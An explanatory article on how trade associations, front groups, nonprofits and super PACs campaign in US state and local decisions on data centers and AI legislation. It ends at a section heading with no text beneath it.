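# Third-party advocacy in state and local fights over data centers and AI rules

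## What is third-party advocacy, and whose decisions does it target?

Third-party advocacy is campaigning that serves the interest of a company or donor but is done by another organization or author. Examples include a chamber of commerce asking legislators for a tax break that one of its members wants, and a retired official signing a newspaper column that a company's publicist drafted. The practice is old and often harmless. It is now widespread in U.S. state and local politics over artificial intelligence, because state and local officials control much of what AI companies need. Counties and cities decide where companies may build data centers, the large buildings that house the servers AI models run on. States decide how to tax those buildings and on what terms they get electricity. State legislatures also write many of the rules for AI developers, since Congress has not passed a general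 AI law.

### One data center, four approvals

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt data center on farmland at the edge of a county. According to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, a facility that size uses about as much electricity in a year as 81,000 homes. A typical data center employs about 1,500 people during construction and far fewer once it opens. Neighbors will have views on the land, electricity and jobs, as well as on water and noise.

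The developer first needs the county to rezone the land. A zoning code sets out what an owner may build on each parcel. Where the code allows data centers "by right", county staff check the plans and no elected official votes. Otherwise, an appointed planning commission usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected county board then votes. Counties have been closing the by-right route. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia among those that have switched to special permits, with noise studies and public hearings. A campaign at this stage has to persuade only a few people. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that the Memphis City Council rejected an 18-month moratorium (a temporary ban on approving or building data centers) in a 6-6 tie,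 then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5 in October 2026, so one changed vote would have reversed either result. Residents at such hearings may also know less than the officials, because elected officials often sign nondisclosure agreements as part of data center deals, according to NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026).

The sales tax exemption comes from the state legislature. Kansas, for example, began one in July 2025 for new data centers that invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 jobs within two years. Once such a law exists, a state agency typically just checks whether each project qualifies, so opponents of the subsidy have to fight the statute, probably before they know of a specific project. Property tax breaks are more local. A county or a development authority often negotiates one for an individual project, as New York's Industrial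 Development Agencies have done for large data centers. In some states the incentives cost more than $1 billion a year, according to *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), a set of slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Scott cites a finding by the advocacy group Good Jobs First that 36 states have subsidies specifically for data centers and only 11 of them disclose which companies benefit.

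A state's public utility commission, a small group of regulators appointed by governors in most states and elected in some, decides the electricity rates and contract terms for very large customers. The electric utility proposes these terms in a large-load tariff, which the commission approves, changes or rejects after a proceeding much like a trial. Anyone can send in a comment, but the parties with real leverage are the "intervenors", who file expert testimony and question the utility's witnesses, and who need lawyers and consultants to do it. Twenty states have authorized programs that can pay those costs for members of the public, according to *Corporate Power*, part of a toolkit from the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns to restrict data centers. Legislators can also influence the commission, as Virginia and Oregon did in 2025 with laws that direct regulators to treat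 data centers as a separate class of customer. MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state bills, found 27 states considering legislation on large loads in 2026.

The last decision is the air permit, which the site needs because its backup generators burn diesel or gas. The state environmental agency issues it, usually after a period for written comments. The agency decides whether the emissions meet the legal limits, so a thousand letters saying that nobody wants the building should count for little. A governor can change that, as in New York, where a 2026 order paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. That order would have stopped the hypothetical project at this stage, whatever its county decided. In Maine, the legislature voted to bar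 permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

Voters sometimes make the decision themselves. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and chose tighter control in 46.

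### How a state AI law gets made

Rules for AI developers come mostly from state legislatures. A legislator introduces a bill, a committee hears testimony and usually amends it, the two chambers vote (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Much of the bargaining happens in committee, over which companies count as developers, how large a model has to be before the law applies, and who can sue. An agency or the attorney general may then write detailed regulations, with another round of public comment. Many legislatures meet for only a few months a year and have small staffs, so an outsider who brings a draft bill or a study can have a lot of influence.

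Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, can undo all of that work. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute displaces state law that conflicts with it. The argument for preemption is consistency, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, makes this complaint. The usual reply is that preemption without a federal standard to replace the state ones leaves no rules at all.

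So far the preemption campaign has won less than it asked for. Congress dropped a 10-year ban on new state AI laws from the 2025 federal budget bill before the bill became law that July. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. An executive order cannot void a state law, so this one sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directs the Commerce Department to withhold up to $42 billion in broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), which suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the number of laws.

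Preemption is also an issue between states and their counties. MultiState (2026) reports that South Dakota passed a law prohibiting the state from limiting local governments' authority to regulate or ban data centers. Other states have begun to override local preferences. An organization that expects to lose at one level of government has a reason to move the decision to another, so many campaign at several levels at once.

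### Who is speaking, and to whom

In the hypothetical county, the developer's lawyer speaks at the rezoning hearing and gives the developer's name. The company is making its case, or lobbying, in its own name, so the board can give the testimony less weight. If the state chamber of commerce speaks next, and the developer is one of its several hundred members, that is third-party advocacy. Nothing about it is hidden if the chamber says whom it represents.

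A group with a name like Neighbors for a Stronger County is a front group if the developer set it up and pays its bills. A front group presents itself as independent while its sponsor creates, funds or runs it. If the group hires people to fill seats in matching shirts, or sends the board form letters signed by residents who barely know what they signed, it is astroturfing, which means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public support. The term plays on "grassroots" and comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. The retired official's column is a placed op-ed, an opinion article that an interested organization arranged, drafted or pitched, whoever signs it and whether or not the signer believes it.

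Grassroots lobbying is spending to get the public to press officials, rather than contacting the officials directly. A mailer that tells residents to call their county supervisor is grassroots lobbying whether it comes from a front group or carries the developer's own logo. The term refers to who gets the message, regardless of whether the sender is honest. Calling a campaign "astroturfing" or its sponsor a "front group" is an accusation of creating a false impression, and it needs evidence about money or control. It is hard to tell whether an association is a front group when it has two hundred members and one of them pays most of the budget.

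The legal form of an organization does not settle the question either, but it does fix what the organization may do.

| Form | What it is | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Tax-exempt nonprofit, the usual form of a think tank | Publish research freely; lobby to a limited extent; support no candidate |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Tax-exempt nonprofit that promotes a cause | Lobby without limit; support candidates, if that is not its main activity |
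| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Tax-exempt membership body that represents an industry | Lobby without limit; support candidates, if that is not its main activity |
| Super PAC | Political committee | Raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates; give them nothing directly |
| Shell company | Business entity with little activity of its own, often a limited liability company | Buy land, sign contracts, apply for permits; donate where state law lets companies donate |

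The numbers refer to paragraphs of the federal tax code. Only the super PAC routinely has to name its donors in public. The AI Now Institute counts 23 states that prohibit corporations from contributing to political campaigns, but corporations can spend independently of campaigns in every state.

Treasury regulations define a charity's lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, which does not include decisions by zoning boards and similar administrative bodies. A think tank can therefore argue about a data center before a zoning board or utility commission without using up its lobbying allowance. However, a county board's vote on a zoning ordinance does count as legislation.

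### Why use another voice

The obvious reason to use a third party is credibility. A developer who promises that a data center will lower everyone's property taxes plainly gains from being believed, while a local business owner or economist who says the same thing seems to gain less. Using a third party also distances the company from the campaign. If the campaign offends people, the company's name may never come up, and the company can stop paying and leave.

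Cost is probably the more important reason in local politics. A tax exemption helps every data center company in the state, so each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. An association can avoid this by charging dues. The need to share costs has grown as decisions have moved to local governments. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, points out that lobbying hundreds of local governments at once is complex, and that local opponents have a better chance of steering the process at that level. Law firms openly sell advice on how to handle these fights. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) recommends that developers adopt a public affairs plan to give officials "facts and analysis" and to "test and shape public opinion".

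Much of this activity is legitimate, and some of it is useful. Small firms that could never hire a lobbyist get one through their association, and a town council facing its first data center may have nobody on staff who has read a large-load tariff. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities, an association of local governments, published a tracker in the summer of 2026 so that councils could see what others had done. Opponents of data centers organize as well. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local elected officials on stopping or slowing data centers, states on its first page that it adapts the AI Now Institute's toolkit, so readers can tell where it came from.

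### Bills and bans in 2025 and 2026

Counts of local restrictions vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local moratoriums in July 2026, S&P Global reported. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, from August, cites the news site Heatmap for more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. Some of the gap arises because not every restriction is a moratorium. But the low counts must also miss many moratoriums. A Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 local governments with moratoriums in Georgia alone, which would leave about 15 for the rest of the country if the total were 54. The true number looks much closer to several hundred, and ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have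 paused data centers*, from October 2026, supports that estimate.

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due online in 2027. McGuireWoods, which advises developers, gives an estimate of $64 billion in projects blocked or delayed. Many restrictions may cover places where no one had yet asked to build. Boise, Idaho, for example, had no application pending when it adopted its moratorium on "mega data centers" in November 2026.

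State legislatures are also considering more data center bills. Latitude Media's *State capitols are catching up to the data center boom* (2026), using the same method each year, counted 151 bills mainly about data centers in all of 2025 and 264 in 2026 by April 21. Bernard (2026), who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, used a broader count in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* and found 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, some of which began work in 2025. Of those bills, 47 had been enacted or adopted by the end of July. About 11 percent dealt with creating or increasing incentives, down from 32 percent in his count a year earlier.

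Bills on AI itself are more numerous. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* shows fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, and Engine puts the total for the 2026 sessions above 1,500, in 45 states. Those totals include almost any bill that mentions AI. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop and deploy AI. It found 210 for 2025, of which 20 had passed.

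## How does a national trade group come to speak as a local one?

The Data Center Coalition is the leading US trade association for companies that own or run data centers. It lobbies legislatures and appears before utility commissions under its own name. Since 2024 it has also set up nonprofits with names like Virginia Connects and Oregon Connects, which advertise in eight states. Someone who sees one of their commercials learns the local name but may learn nothing about the coalition. Tax returns, campaign finance reports and reporting by a few journalists show most of how this arrangement came about, but not who pays for it.

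### The coalition since 2019

The coalition began in 2019 in Leesburg, the seat of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 data centers. It had no employees. Its first tax return, republished on the website Civic Intelligence, shows that a company called Center Strategies LLC handled daily management under contract. The coalition later reported that its president, Josh Levi, worked through that company. Levi came from the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a regional business group where he had run policy since at least 2013, according to Civic Intelligence's *Josh Levi*. By September 2025 he had 15 full-time staff.

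The coalition's members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as firms that mostly build and rent out data centers, such as Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure, according to *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* (Hendrix, 2025). Under bylaws the coalition rewrote in 2024, three of its five membership classes require at least 150 megawatts of capacity in North America, which makes it harder for small firms to join. The bylaws also exclude most companies that mainly mine cryptocurrency or trade in land and development rights. A county chamber of commerce or a landowner hoping to sell a farm would not qualify, which may be one reason to have separate groups they can join.

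ProPublica's *Data Center Coalition* collects the returns for every year so far.

| Period | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2020 | $525,000 (later restated as about $304,000) | $237,072 |
| Year to June 2021 | $408,102 | $398,233 |
| Year to June 2022 | $706,223 | $540,183 |
| July to December 2022 | $582,558 | $571,539 |
| 2023 | $2,518,247 | $2,490,280 |
| 2024 | $4,671,201 | $4,491,903 |

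News reports usually give the coalition's revenue at launch as $304,000, while its first return lists $525,000. The gap of $220,833 exactly matches the deferred revenue that Civic Intelligence shows at the start of the following year, so members had paid some of their dues in advance, and the coalition later moved that money out of its first year.

The $582,558 for 2022 covers only six months, because the coalition switched from a June year-end to a December one. Hendrix compares it with the 2023 total as the prior year's figure, which makes revenue seem to have quadrupled. At that half-year's pace, all of 2022 would have brought in about $1.2 million. Measured from that estimate, revenue still roughly doubled in 2023 and almost doubled again in 2024.

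Until 2023, nearly all of the coalition's revenue came from dues and other fees for services. In 2024 it reported $2.6 million, more than half of its revenue, as "contributions", and its public return does not list the contributors. Dues and fees fell by about $500,000 that year, so some of the contributions are probably payments from the same members under a new heading.

The coalition spent most heavily on utility cases. Civic Intelligence's line-by-line breakdown of its 2024 tax return shows $1.3 million for outside "regulatory services", against $536,000 for outside lobbyists and $255,000 for advertising. The coalition has to give its name in a rate case, and its lobbying is also on the public record. *Lobbyists Employed*, from the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), a nonprofit that tracks money in state politics, lists lawyers at two large firms who have registered to lobby for the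 coalition in Virginia. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the coalition spent more than $500,000 on lobbying in Washington in a single quarter.

The coalition's political committee is called VA Digital Infrastructure PAC, a name that might not tell a voter which industry is behind it. One state senator's campaign filing, Virginia State Board of Elections' *Large Contribution Report* (2025), gives the committee the same Leesburg address as the coalition, and VPAP's *Data Center Coalition* lists the committee under the coalition's name. Virginia requires the committee to disclose its donors. By the end of 2025 it had raised about $640,000, according to Virginia State Board of Elections' *Reports for VA Digital Infrastructure PAC (PAC-24-00021)*. Three data center companies supplied about four-fifths of the money, with Stack Infrastructure giving $250,000, CloudHQ $175,000 and Vantage Data Centers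 $100,000. Amazon gave $75,000. In the weeks around the November 2025 election, the committee mostly wrote checks of $1,500 to $5,000 to state delegates of both parties.

### Virginia Connects

The coalition could already take part in local disputes under its own name. Levi has spoken at a county commissioners' meeting in Calvert County, Maryland, and told a Mississippi newspaper that he sees no negatives to data centers. But it is easy to discount what a trade association's president says, and one person can attend only so many local meetings.

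In 2024, while Virginia legislators were considering bills that could have hurt the industry, the coalition set up a new organization. In *News & Resources* on its website, the Data Center Coalition announced that it had "recently established Virginia Connects", which it described as a broad coalition of stakeholders that had applied for 501(c)(4) status. Levi is president of both organizations. On the 2024 return for Virginia Connects, he reported working ten hours a week without pay.

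Virginia Connects spent about $700,000 in fiscal year 2024 to promote data centers to Virginians by mail, text message and other means, according to *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026). That is nearly three times what the coalition spent on advertising under its own name. The group also made videos, including one in which a narrator says "Virginia's data centers are there for you" and another that pairs a claim about national security with pictures of fighter jets, the Kremlin and Xi Jinping. Hendrix found that two of the videos had 5.7 million and 4.2 million views on a YouTube channel with fewer than 200 subscribers. Those counts mostly reflect advertising spending, because a Richmond public affairs agency had paid to promote the videos.

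The coalition probably did not pay for all this out of its dues. Its 2024 return lists $8,000 in grants to other organizations, and its itemized professional fees leave no room for a transfer of several hundred thousand dollars. Unless the two returns cover different months, most of the money for Virginia Connects probably came straight from companies or other donors. That fits what Levi told the Prince William Times, a local newspaper. He said the group shared some industry backers with the coalition and was also backed by local chambers of commerce and real estate developers. As a 501(c)(4), Virginia Connects does not have to name any of them on its public return.

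Levi also told the newspaper that Virginia Connects would not support campaigns or candidates. The coalition has its political committee for that.

### One ad, eight states

The other state groups came later. Miller (2025) reports in *Data centers have a political problem* that several candidates won elections in November 2025 by campaigning against data centers, and the industry responded by buying ads to improve its image. By the summer of 2026, the groups included Texas Connects, Indiana Connects, Pennsylvania Connects, North Carolina Connects, Connected Ohio, Connected Georgia and Oregon Connects. Levi calls the whole set America Connects. In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for the groups' ads in five of the eight states.

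Reporters linked the groups to the coalition through several kinds of records, starting with business registrations. Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, found that Levi had registered Oregon Connects with the state on March 4, 2026, as a "social welfare organization that promotes data centers". The Oregon House passed a bill the same day with a one-year pause on one of the state's property tax breaks for data centers. The timing may have more to do with the national rollout than with that bill, because a group that registers on the day of a vote cannot have done much to influence it, and the ads came afterward.

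Tax returns were a second source, but so far only for Virginia, where the return lists Levi as principal officer. The groups that started in 2026 will not have to file returns for that year until 2027, and they could file late that year, since the coalition filed its own 2024 return in November 2025.

Jackson and Totoni found that several of the websites use similar templates, and that the sites for Indiana, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Georgia and Oregon share one Google Ads ID, a code that Google assigns to an advertiser. The shared ID means that somebody is running the five sites' advertising together. But five separate clients could have hired the same agency, so the registration papers and Levi's own statements are better evidence of control.

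The ads are the easiest link for an ordinary viewer to check, by comparing those shown in different states. Baumhardt describes the 30-second Oregon spot as nearly identical to ads in at least six other states. A woman talks about homes, hospitals and businesses over footage of a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner, with a few aerial shots of Portland and the coast. The ad closes with "Oregon's data centers: committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't," and the ads in the other states use a similar line.

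According to Federal Communications Commission data, North Carolina Connects spent nearly $370,000 in about a month on more than 740 television ads across 189 channels, or about $500 an ad. Virginia Connects and Pennsylvania Connects also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on television. Baumhardt found no television spending yet for Oregon, Ohio or Indiana in the data, which excludes online advertising.

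Levi does not deny the connection. He told Baumhardt that the Oregon campaign is meant to provide transparency, and that the industry wants people to understand what data centers do, how they use water and how they pay for energy. He described America Connects to Jackson and Totoni as a group of stakeholders who want to educate communities about the benefits of data centers. The coalition was less direct about its role in North Carolina. In an interview for Inside Climate News' *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring*, its head of state policy, Dan Diorio, would not answer questions about the link and pointed the reporter to a written statement. The statement describes the coalition as one of the "stakeholders from the data center ecosystem" whom North Carolina Connects represents, which makes the founder sound like one member among many. Spokespeople for Oregon Connects would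 not say who was funding the ads.

These groups meet the usual definition of front groups. The coalition created them, and its president runs at least the one whose tax return is public. The North Carolina ads do not disclose the coalition's role, and the websites Inside Climate News examined offer no contact information beyond an online form. The deception is fairly mild, because the groups are plainly not neutral and the coalition generally admits to them when a reporter asks. Mitzi Parrott, a North Carolina resident whose land may border a proposed data center, saw the commercial on the evening news and figured that "somebody in the data center industry had to be behind it". She was right, but she could not have learned from the ad that Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the coalition.

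Astroturfing would be a more serious charge, and the evidence for it is weaker. Dirk Knudsen, who edits a community newspaper in Hillsboro, Oregon, called the campaign an out-of-state "public affairs blitz." That seems a fair description of where it came from. But these groups mostly buy ads, and the reporting on America Connects does not show paid crowds or letters in the names of residents who never wrote them.

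### Do data centers pay their own energy costs?

The ads all make a version of the same promise, and small differences in the wording matter a good deal.

The line in the North Carolina ads is "We pay for every single kilowatt hour." This is almost certainly true, but other businesses also pay for their electricity. The ads don't mention that, according to Inside Climate News, most data centers in the state paid no sales tax on electricity until the legislature repealed their exemption in early July 2026. The exemption was worth as much as $2.2 million a year for a project using 100 megawatts. The ads seem to have started before the repeal, so North Carolinians probably saw them for some weeks while the exemption was still in force. Data centers there also keep an exemption on certain equipment, worth more than $45 million a year.

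Moore quotes a stronger version, that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs". But a data center can pay its whole bill while households cover part of the cost of a plant that the utility built mainly to serve it. Utilities recover the cost of power plants and transmission lines from their customers over decades, and regulators decide how much each class of customer pays. If the data center never opens, or uses less power than its owner forecast, other customers may have to pay even more. Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy nonprofit, told Moore that the cost of new power plants is "distinctly not being covered in most situations" that regulators have seen. He added that some transmission agreements push costs onto all consumers.

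The industry's best evidence comes from Virginia. George Mason University's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) reports that the legislature's own auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in 2024 that data centers were paying their own way at that point, but warned about what could happen if growth continued without constraint. This finding deserves more weight than an advocate's quote on either side, but it covers only one point in time in the state with the longest experience of the industry.

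Whether the promise holds elsewhere depends a lot on each state's large-load tariff, and the coalition has tried to influence those tariffs. According to Hendrix, it was "very disappointed" when Ohio regulators adopted a tariff that makes data centers pay more of the upfront cost. In Indiana, it joined a settlement with a utility and a consumer group. A company can reasonably promise to pay its costs while disputing what those costs are, but a viewer who hears the promise would probably not expect its sponsor to have fought the Ohio rule.

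The Oregon version is the hardest to defend, because it mentions "their costs" without limiting them to energy. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a left-leaning nonprofit, objected that companies committed to paying their costs would not take hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax abatements. Baumhardt cites The Oregonian's calculation that data centers will save $85 million this year from a single abatement program, even with the one-year pause. The eleven largest beneficiaries in Hillsboro, all owned by tech companies, will save an average of $294,000 in property tax for each full-time employee. A state may have good reasons to offer such abatements, since a data center might otherwise go elsewhere, but the owners are still not paying for local services at the normal rate.

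The ads are accurate about electricity use, but they go well beyond the evidence if read as a claim about the full cost of serving data centers in every state.

### Other groups with other names

America Connects is the largest set of local brands with a single known organizer. Jackson and Totoni compare several other ways the industry campaigns without using a company's name.

Missourians for Data and Technology Advancement, or MODATA, describes itself as a statewide coalition. In February 2026 the television station KSDK reported on a MODATA ad that quoted the Jefferson County executive, who told the station they knew nothing about the group. Axiom Strategies, a public relations firm, had bought the ad. MODATA responded that it tracks and amplifies positive comments from officials. That is a normal use of public remarks, but readers tend to take a quotation in an ad as an endorsement of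 the advertiser. A spokesman described the backers as businesses, utilities, labor organizations and developers, but the group's website does not list any of them. When residents of Franklin County fought a project called Gateway Digital Campus, MODATA promised $50 million for local schools, police, fire departments and parks on behalf of people it had not named.

Fauquier Forward is much smaller than America Connects. It argues that data centers would bring tax revenue to Fauquier County, Virginia, and has posted dozens of TikTok videos that drew little response. The Fauquier Times found that the contact on its Facebook page was a co-founder of Gigaland, a data center development company. This looks like a local version of the same arrangement, with a single developer in place of an industry. But a shared contact is weaker evidence than a registration form, and it does not establish who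 funds the group.

The Consumer Energy Alliance took up data centers under its existing name, and it already called itself "the voice of the energy consumer." In February 2026 it told Connecticut legislators that policies favorable to the industry were a win for working families. According to the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that criticizes utilities, energy companies fund the alliance and a private public relations firm operates it. Utilities have reason to want data centers because a very large customer lets them sell more power and build more. In spring 2026 the alliance increased its work on data centers in Missouri and Indiana. Its name could mislead people more than "Oregon Connects" does, because a legislator might think the alliance speaks for the households that pay the bills.

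NetChoice, a Washington trade association, is one of the more open groups. It publishes its membership, which includes Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, TikTok and X. When residents of Montgomery County, Missouri, opposed a $10 billion Amazon project, NetChoice argued that data centers pay property taxes that fund schools and roads. Anyone who looked up the group could have found Amazon among its members. American Edge, an advocacy group with links to Meta, makes a similar argument but does not reveal its donors. It has published briefs on data centers and local budgets in places like Calvert County, Maryland, and its chief executive, Doug Kelly, warned leaders not to "hastily slam the door shut" on the opportunity. A county commissioner who received its argument would have to look for Meta's interest in it.

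Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jackson and Totoni cite a May 2026 Wired report that the group had recruited social media influencers to promote data centers. At the end of August, the group announced a new campaign that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and told the news site Axios that it had $50 million. That is more than ten times the coalition's 2024 revenue. The same week, CoStar, a real estate news service, reported on a new infrastructure coalition backed by major data center developers.

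Opponents have an umbrella group too, the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition* lists its members, which include Clean Virginia, the American Battlefield Trust and Citizens for Fauquier County. The list lets an official find out whose views a witness represents, though it does not show who funds the members. The websites of the America Connects groups provide neither kind of information.

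### Ads in the company's own name

Meta has also campaigned directly, spending more than $6 million on television ads in state capitals and Washington, according to the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers*. One ad is set in Altoona, Iowa, a town of 20,000 near Des Moines. It shows a diner, a farm and a high school football field while a narrator presents Meta's data center as a boon to the local economy.

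Meta's advertising resembles the Oregon ad, with familiar places, ordinary people and little about servers, but viewers know it comes from Meta. Diane Papan, a California legislator, could respond to it directly, and she worried that towns would commit to the industry and ask ten years later what they had done to themselves. Meta told its small-town story under its own name, but it also belongs to the Data Center Coalition, so it can still advocate through a trade group.

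## Who campaigns for and against state AI rules?

Rules for AI developers produce different alliances from data centers. A data center affects neighbors, who often learn of it from a zoning notice, and most of the AI industry wants it built. A bill on how developers must test their most powerful models mostly draws in companies, investors, researchers and professional advocates, and the companies disagree with each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported state bills that its rival OpenAI opposed or tried to soften. Both sides therefore have AI money behind them, and both use nonprofits and super PACs whose names do not reveal that funding.

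### Three bills in two states

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophes such as mass casualties. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode), which students founded. A sponsor in California is an outside organization that formally backs a bill and often helps write it. Legislative staff name the sponsors in their published analyses, but those analyses don't show who funded the sponsors of SB 1047.

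Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill in their own names. Trade groups including TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it. They argued that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, discourage the free release of models, and regulate something that Congress should handle. Some opponents added that startup founders could go to jail. That claim rested on a clause that made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so the risk of jail applied to people who lied to the state. Few startups could have afforded to train a model that met the bill's $100 million threshold.

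In August 2024, Wiener dropped the bill's perjury clause and a proposed state agency, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The other large companies remained opposed, which suggests that they objected more to any state liability law than to the details. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

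SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, relied on disclosure instead of liability. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. Trade groups still objected to separate state rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as having met California's rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

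During that campaign, OpenAI also tried to find out who was funding its critics. It subpoenaed Encode in connection with its legal fight with Elon Musk, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena demanded his private messages with legislators about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups attacking it, and Encode denied receiving money from him. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI catastrophe, has given money to Encode and received $10 million from Musk in 2015. But a ten-year-old gift to one of Encode's funders is weak evidence that Musk directed Encode's lobbying, and OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages about a state bill to investigate Musk's role.

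New York's RAISE Act changed most after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. New York governors often negotiate amendments before they sign a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to SB 53 and cut the top fine to $3 million.

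While she was deciding, the AI Alliance paid for Facebook and Instagram ads that warned of lost jobs. IBM and Meta founded the alliance in 2023. Its members include universities, so a New Yorker who saw an ad could easily have taken it for the view of a research network. The ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000, according to Meta's public ad library, far less than what was spent later.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

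Leading the Future is the largest super PAC network devoted to AI. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the network began in August 2025 with $100 million and planned to defeat candidates who favor stricter regulation. It works through two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In November 2025 it named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

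The network's donors are public and include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Federal filings showed $75.1 million raised by September 2026, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). The $100 million announced at the start probably included pledges. In October, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

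Most of the spending went into primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis of federal records by the news site The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future and its main opponent, a network called Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June to Micah Lasher and said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." By late October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million.

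The Intercept also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Naming a new company can satisfy a requirement to list payees while revealing little about who ultimately received the money.

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, is a 501(c)(4). By the end of 2025 it had received $500,000 from the super PAC, Leading the Future. Most of the $50 million it reported to Axios eight months later probably came from direct gifts, whose donors it does not have to name in any public filing. By then, Leading the Future had raised about $75 million and spent more than $28 million on congressional races through its affiliates. Giving Build American AI everything left would have provided only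 about $47 million and left the super PAC with nothing to spend in the autumn.

The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, once advised Ajit Pai, a Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. He later worked for Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Moore reports that Leamer is also a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a nonprofit that a watchdog has traced to the Koch political network. Build American AI plans another super PAC, Building the Future, to support federal candidates and candidates in the states, whose legislatures write AI rules.

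The group's campaign for data centers started in three states where its backers have interests. OpenAI plans a $15 billion data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and another large one in central Ohio. In Kansas, candidates for governor in both parties' primaries had argued over a moratorium. One of the group's posts said of the workers who build such infrastructure, "Their jobs are not temporary." Ecarma responds that even large sites need fewer than 200 permanent staff. Electricians can move from one site to the next while the building boom lasts, so the post may be right about their trade, but it misleads a town that expects the jobs to stay.

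### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

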